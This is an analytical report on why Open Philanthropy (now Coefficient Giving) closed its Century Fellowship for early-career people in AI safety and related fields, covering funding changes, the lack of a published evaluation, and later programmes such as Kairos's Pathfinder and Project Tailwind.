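The organisers say 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Some have joined Coefficient Giving, the programme's funder. The figure is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the programme's effect, because the programme recruits people who want to join technical AI safety teams within a year and selects the strongest. Many of them might have found such jobs anyway. The organisers also recommend four similar programmes to applicants.

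The Century Fellowship's share of the credit is smaller still, and hard to estimate. It supported Karbing while she started the Hub, which provided staff and a budget for Labs. But Open Philanthropy funded the Hub's development and contractors through separate grants, and could have paid Karbing that way too. The fellowship made a large difference only if she would otherwise have taken another job and nobody else would have built up the Labs programme. The Oxford students were already running similar projects, so someone else might well have built it up, perhaps a year or two later.

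## Why did the programme close, and was it ever evaluated?

Open Philanthropy closed the fellowship after coming to prefer separate grants like those it had made to the AI Safety Hub. It gave its reasons in a short answer on the programme's web page, which is still on Coefficient Giving's site.

The team had come to think that it should almost always offer early-career people grants that were shorter, tied to a specific activity, or both. That left very few applicants for whom two years of flexible funding was the best choice, and running a separate programme for them was a less efficient use of staff time. Open Philanthropy still thought that grants to early-career people could do a lot of good, and planned to keep making them through its other programmes and possibly new ones. It might reopen the fellowship, but had no concrete plans to do so.

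A grant's length doesn't determine how open its purpose is. A PhD grant is long but tied to an activity, while a grant for six months of exploring careers is short but fairly open. Open Philanthropy did not explain which feature of the fellowship had worked less well, or what had changed its mind. Some fellows may have drifted between projects. Another possibility, which would imply no criticism of the fellows, is that most good applicants already knew what they wanted to do and could apply for money to do it.

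One argument for this kind of programme had been that it saved staff time, because one decision could settle two years of a person's funding. But it saves time only if the person would otherwise have needed several grants in a row, not if they would have found a job after a single six-month grant. Open Philanthropy also had to maintain a separate form and criteria for a programme that overlapped with three others. If the team was right about shorter grants, it made sense to close the fellowship to save staff time.

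### Did the fall in funding play a part?

Open Philanthropy wrote that its decision to close the programme came mainly from considerations specific to the programme, not from recent changes in the funding landscape. Its available assets had fallen by about half during 2022, partly because Meta's share price dropped, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to work on global catastrophic risks.

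Open Philanthropy had less money and more projects in need of it, so it paused most new longtermist commitments that month. Its calls for applications stayed open by default, but staff put off assessing most applications, so Century Fellowship applicants probably had to wait. Karnofsky announced in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (30 January 2023) that the pause had ended about a month earlier. The fellowship then took applications for another eight months, so the pause did not close it.

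The higher standard that followed the pause may have mattered more. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, roughly by how much good they expected per dollar, and divided them into tiers. They compared the cost of funding each tier with what Open Philanthropy's capital could sustain for 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would use it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% in about 50. Karnofsky told grantmakers to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth only under certain conditions. About 40% of the grant money from those 18 months would have fallen into the top four tiers, and another 30% into the fifth.

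A grant in the fifth tier had to take little time to investigate, and grantmakers were to be wary of implying very long-term support because the standard might rise again. The Century Fellowship did poorly on the first condition because staff had to assess each person individually. Its two-year term and possible renewal may have conflicted with the second, though Karnofsky may have had much longer commitments in mind. Open Philanthropy has not disclosed the fellowship's tier, and neither condition applied to grants in the top four.

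Scarcer money would also have weakened the team's earlier argument for spending more to save staff time. That would have made shorter grants more attractive, even if cutting the budget was not the reason for the closure.

Open Philanthropy's own account is reasonably well supported, however. The first cohort cost only $1.9 million over two years, so closing the programme could not have saved much. Karnofsky expected overall longtermist funding to stay level or rise, and Berger later reported a plan to roughly double spending on global catastrophic risks over a few years while keeping the higher standard. The staff shortage was also real. Grantmaking in this area grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff only doubled, so the average staff member was responsible for about three and a half times as much money.

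Open Philanthropy was also willing to say when it thought the change in funding was the reason. Berger wrote that its grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford, was made when FTX money had made resources seem abundant, and that it would not have met the later standard.

The fellowship closed ten months after FTX collapsed. In that time the team could have learned from its first fellows, and the new standard could have made it less willing to pay for long grants. In July 2023 Berger also became sole chief executive, and the Washington Post published its article on student recruitment. Outsiders cannot separate these influences by comparing dates. Open Philanthropy wrote only that the main reasons were specific to the programme. That is the most likely explanation, with tighter funding as a secondary cause.

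### The review that Bergal expected

In the question session accompanying Bergal and Zabel's announcement in August 2022, someone asked who would evaluate the fellowship's success. Bergal replied that someone on her team would "probably" try to review it after it had been running for longer, and would probably share the result with Karnofsky and possibly other advisers. She did not promise to publish it. By the time applications closed, Karnofsky had stepped down as co-chief executive to work full-time on AI risk.

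The team may have done the review. It changed its mind about long, flexible grants, and the first fellows' progress could easily have been part of the reason. But there appears to be no published evaluation of the Century Fellowship, by the funder or anyone else. Berger did not mention the fellowship in his review of 2023, though he discussed several lessons from the year, including the Wytham Abbey grant and slow hiring. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) does not mention it either. This is not very surprising, since Open Philanthropy was giving away more than $750 million a year by 2023.

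Zabel's team did collect evidence about capacity building in general. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes surveys the team ran in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or were likely to. In 2023 they listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, and 60% included a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were listed most often, by 82 of 329 respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66.

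Bergal warned that these results might be skewed because the team had found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations, and because people answering a funder's survey may think first of what it funds. She tried to correct for this when using the data but did not publish the corrected figures.

The Century Fellowship is not on her list of common influences, but that is almost no evidence about whether it worked. The least common entries on the list had five mentions each, and the 2022 cohort had only eight people. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the fellows had barely started. A fellow who was grateful for the money might also have written "Open Philanthropy", as 14 respondents did.

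Two of the personal accounts that Bergal collected are closer to the fellowship's purpose. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo, had a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He said the grant removed his worries about whether AI safety work was financially responsible, and encouraged him because someone had been willing to bet on him. The Century Fellowship was meant to help people in much the same way, but Hobbhahn did not suggest that the grant had to last two years.

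Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, credited one of its career development grants and a fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, with helping him enter the field. He thought he would probably have done so anyway, but much more slowly. If his experience is typical, a grant for one well-chosen step may achieve most of what a long fellowship would. But Bergal acknowledged that she had partly cherry-picked the accounts, and they were unlikely to include people whose grants did not help their careers.

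### Where early-career applicants could go instead

The closest surviving programme was career development and transition funding. Open Philanthropy described applications on its page as open until further notice, and had merged an older biosecurity scholarship into the programme. It offered some of the Century Fellowship's freedom, but for shorter periods. Its example applicants included a machine learning engineer who wanted six months to study and explore careers in AI risk, and a management consultant who wanted three months to look for a way into the field. People who wanted two years without a fixed activity no longer had an obvious place to apply.

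Student organisers saw larger changes. In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would hand the funding of EA university groups back to CEA, which had run a similar programme until 2022. It thought funding such groups well took a lot of energy, and that CEA was better placed to do it because it already mentored organisers and ran retreats for them. Open Philanthropy often wanted to move small grant programmes elsewhere as its portfolio grew, and Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies. For the time being, Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups and people who worked full-time on programmes for students, so the kind of full-time organiser the Century Fellowship had wanted to attract could still apply.

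#### The argument over stipends

At the same time, Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates to organise groups part-time, though it continued to cover group expenses. It called the decision difficult because it thought the stipends had real value. But few student groups in other fields paid their organisers, and it did not want students who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their pay as well. In January 2025 it clarified that it would still pay graduate students who organised groups outside EA, since paying them was more common and their time was on average more valuable.

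Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed. One pointed out that students without family money would find it harder to volunteer, and so would miss out on experience that helped people get jobs in a competitive field. This reader suggested keeping stipends for students in financial need, capped at normal student wages. Another argued that if stipends were a cost-effective way to get good groups, dropping them would mean spending more elsewhere for the same result. Organisers would then, in this reader's view, have to explain why a funder devoted to cost-effectiveness had chosen a worse option to look frugal.

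A third reader replied that the funding was partly meant to improve the groups' reputation. The groups existed to interest students in altruism, and paying their leaders well could make that harder. This is a fair answer to the argument about cost-effectiveness if enough students were put off, but it does not address the worry about poorer students. A modest stipend based on need would have solved much of both problems. The decision also departed from the team's position in 2022, when it preferred to explain unconventional spending rather than avoid it for fear of disapproval.

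#### AI safety groups move to Kairos

In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university group programme completely and handed responsibility for funding most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a charity founded in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy still thought highly of student groups, but believed that organisers benefited from more active support than it had given them. Kairos confirmed the move and said its Pathfinder Fellowship would replace the University Organizer Fellowship, with similar amounts of money for groups.

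Each new group would get $500 to start, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organisers drew up with a mentor. Most organisers would get a card with a spending limit instead of a payment into their bank account, and only selected graduate students might receive a stipend. The Century Fellowship had offered organisers far more money and freedom.

Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, about 26 times what Open Philanthropy recommended for the 2022 Century cohort. Kairos also counted around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after joining its programmes. It described the count as a shallow retrospective, and the count covers only Kairos's own programmes, so it can't replace the missing evaluation of the Century Fellowship.

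### No comparable fellowship since

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and March 2026. It does not appear to have launched another programme that gives individuals about two years of flexible support. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $13,075,301 through an open call for work that helps people into high-impact careers, but the money went to 28 organisations.

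The closest new offer is Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026 for people who want to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Its smallest grants are $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and individuals can apply before they have set up an organisation. Founders whose ideas go well can ask for $2 million or more after as little as three months. The $200,000 minimum matches a Century Fellow's minimum base funding over two years, but Tailwind's money is for developing an idea and building a team, and the work must directly concern catastrophic risks from AI, so it would be a poor fit for a new graduate who wanted time to decide between research and policy.

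By then, money was much less of an obstacle than it had been in 2023. Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building had risen from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. It still described staff time as the main limit on its work, and was responding by making larger grants and deciding faster. For example, it approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

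A programme that chooses a few individuals with care is hard to fit into this way of working. Bergal's team had 11 staff in early 2026 and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or roughly

$150 million ÷ 11 ≈ $13.6 million per staff member.

At that rate, one person would give away the 2022 cohort's $1.9 million in about seven weeks. Selecting and supporting the fellows could easily have taken longer. Dollars per hour is a crude measure, since a few excellent fellows might be worth more than a much larger grant. But Coefficient Giving could have afforded to bring the fellowship back by 2026 and chose to spend its staff's time on other things, which suggests that a shortage of money wasn't the main reason for closing it.
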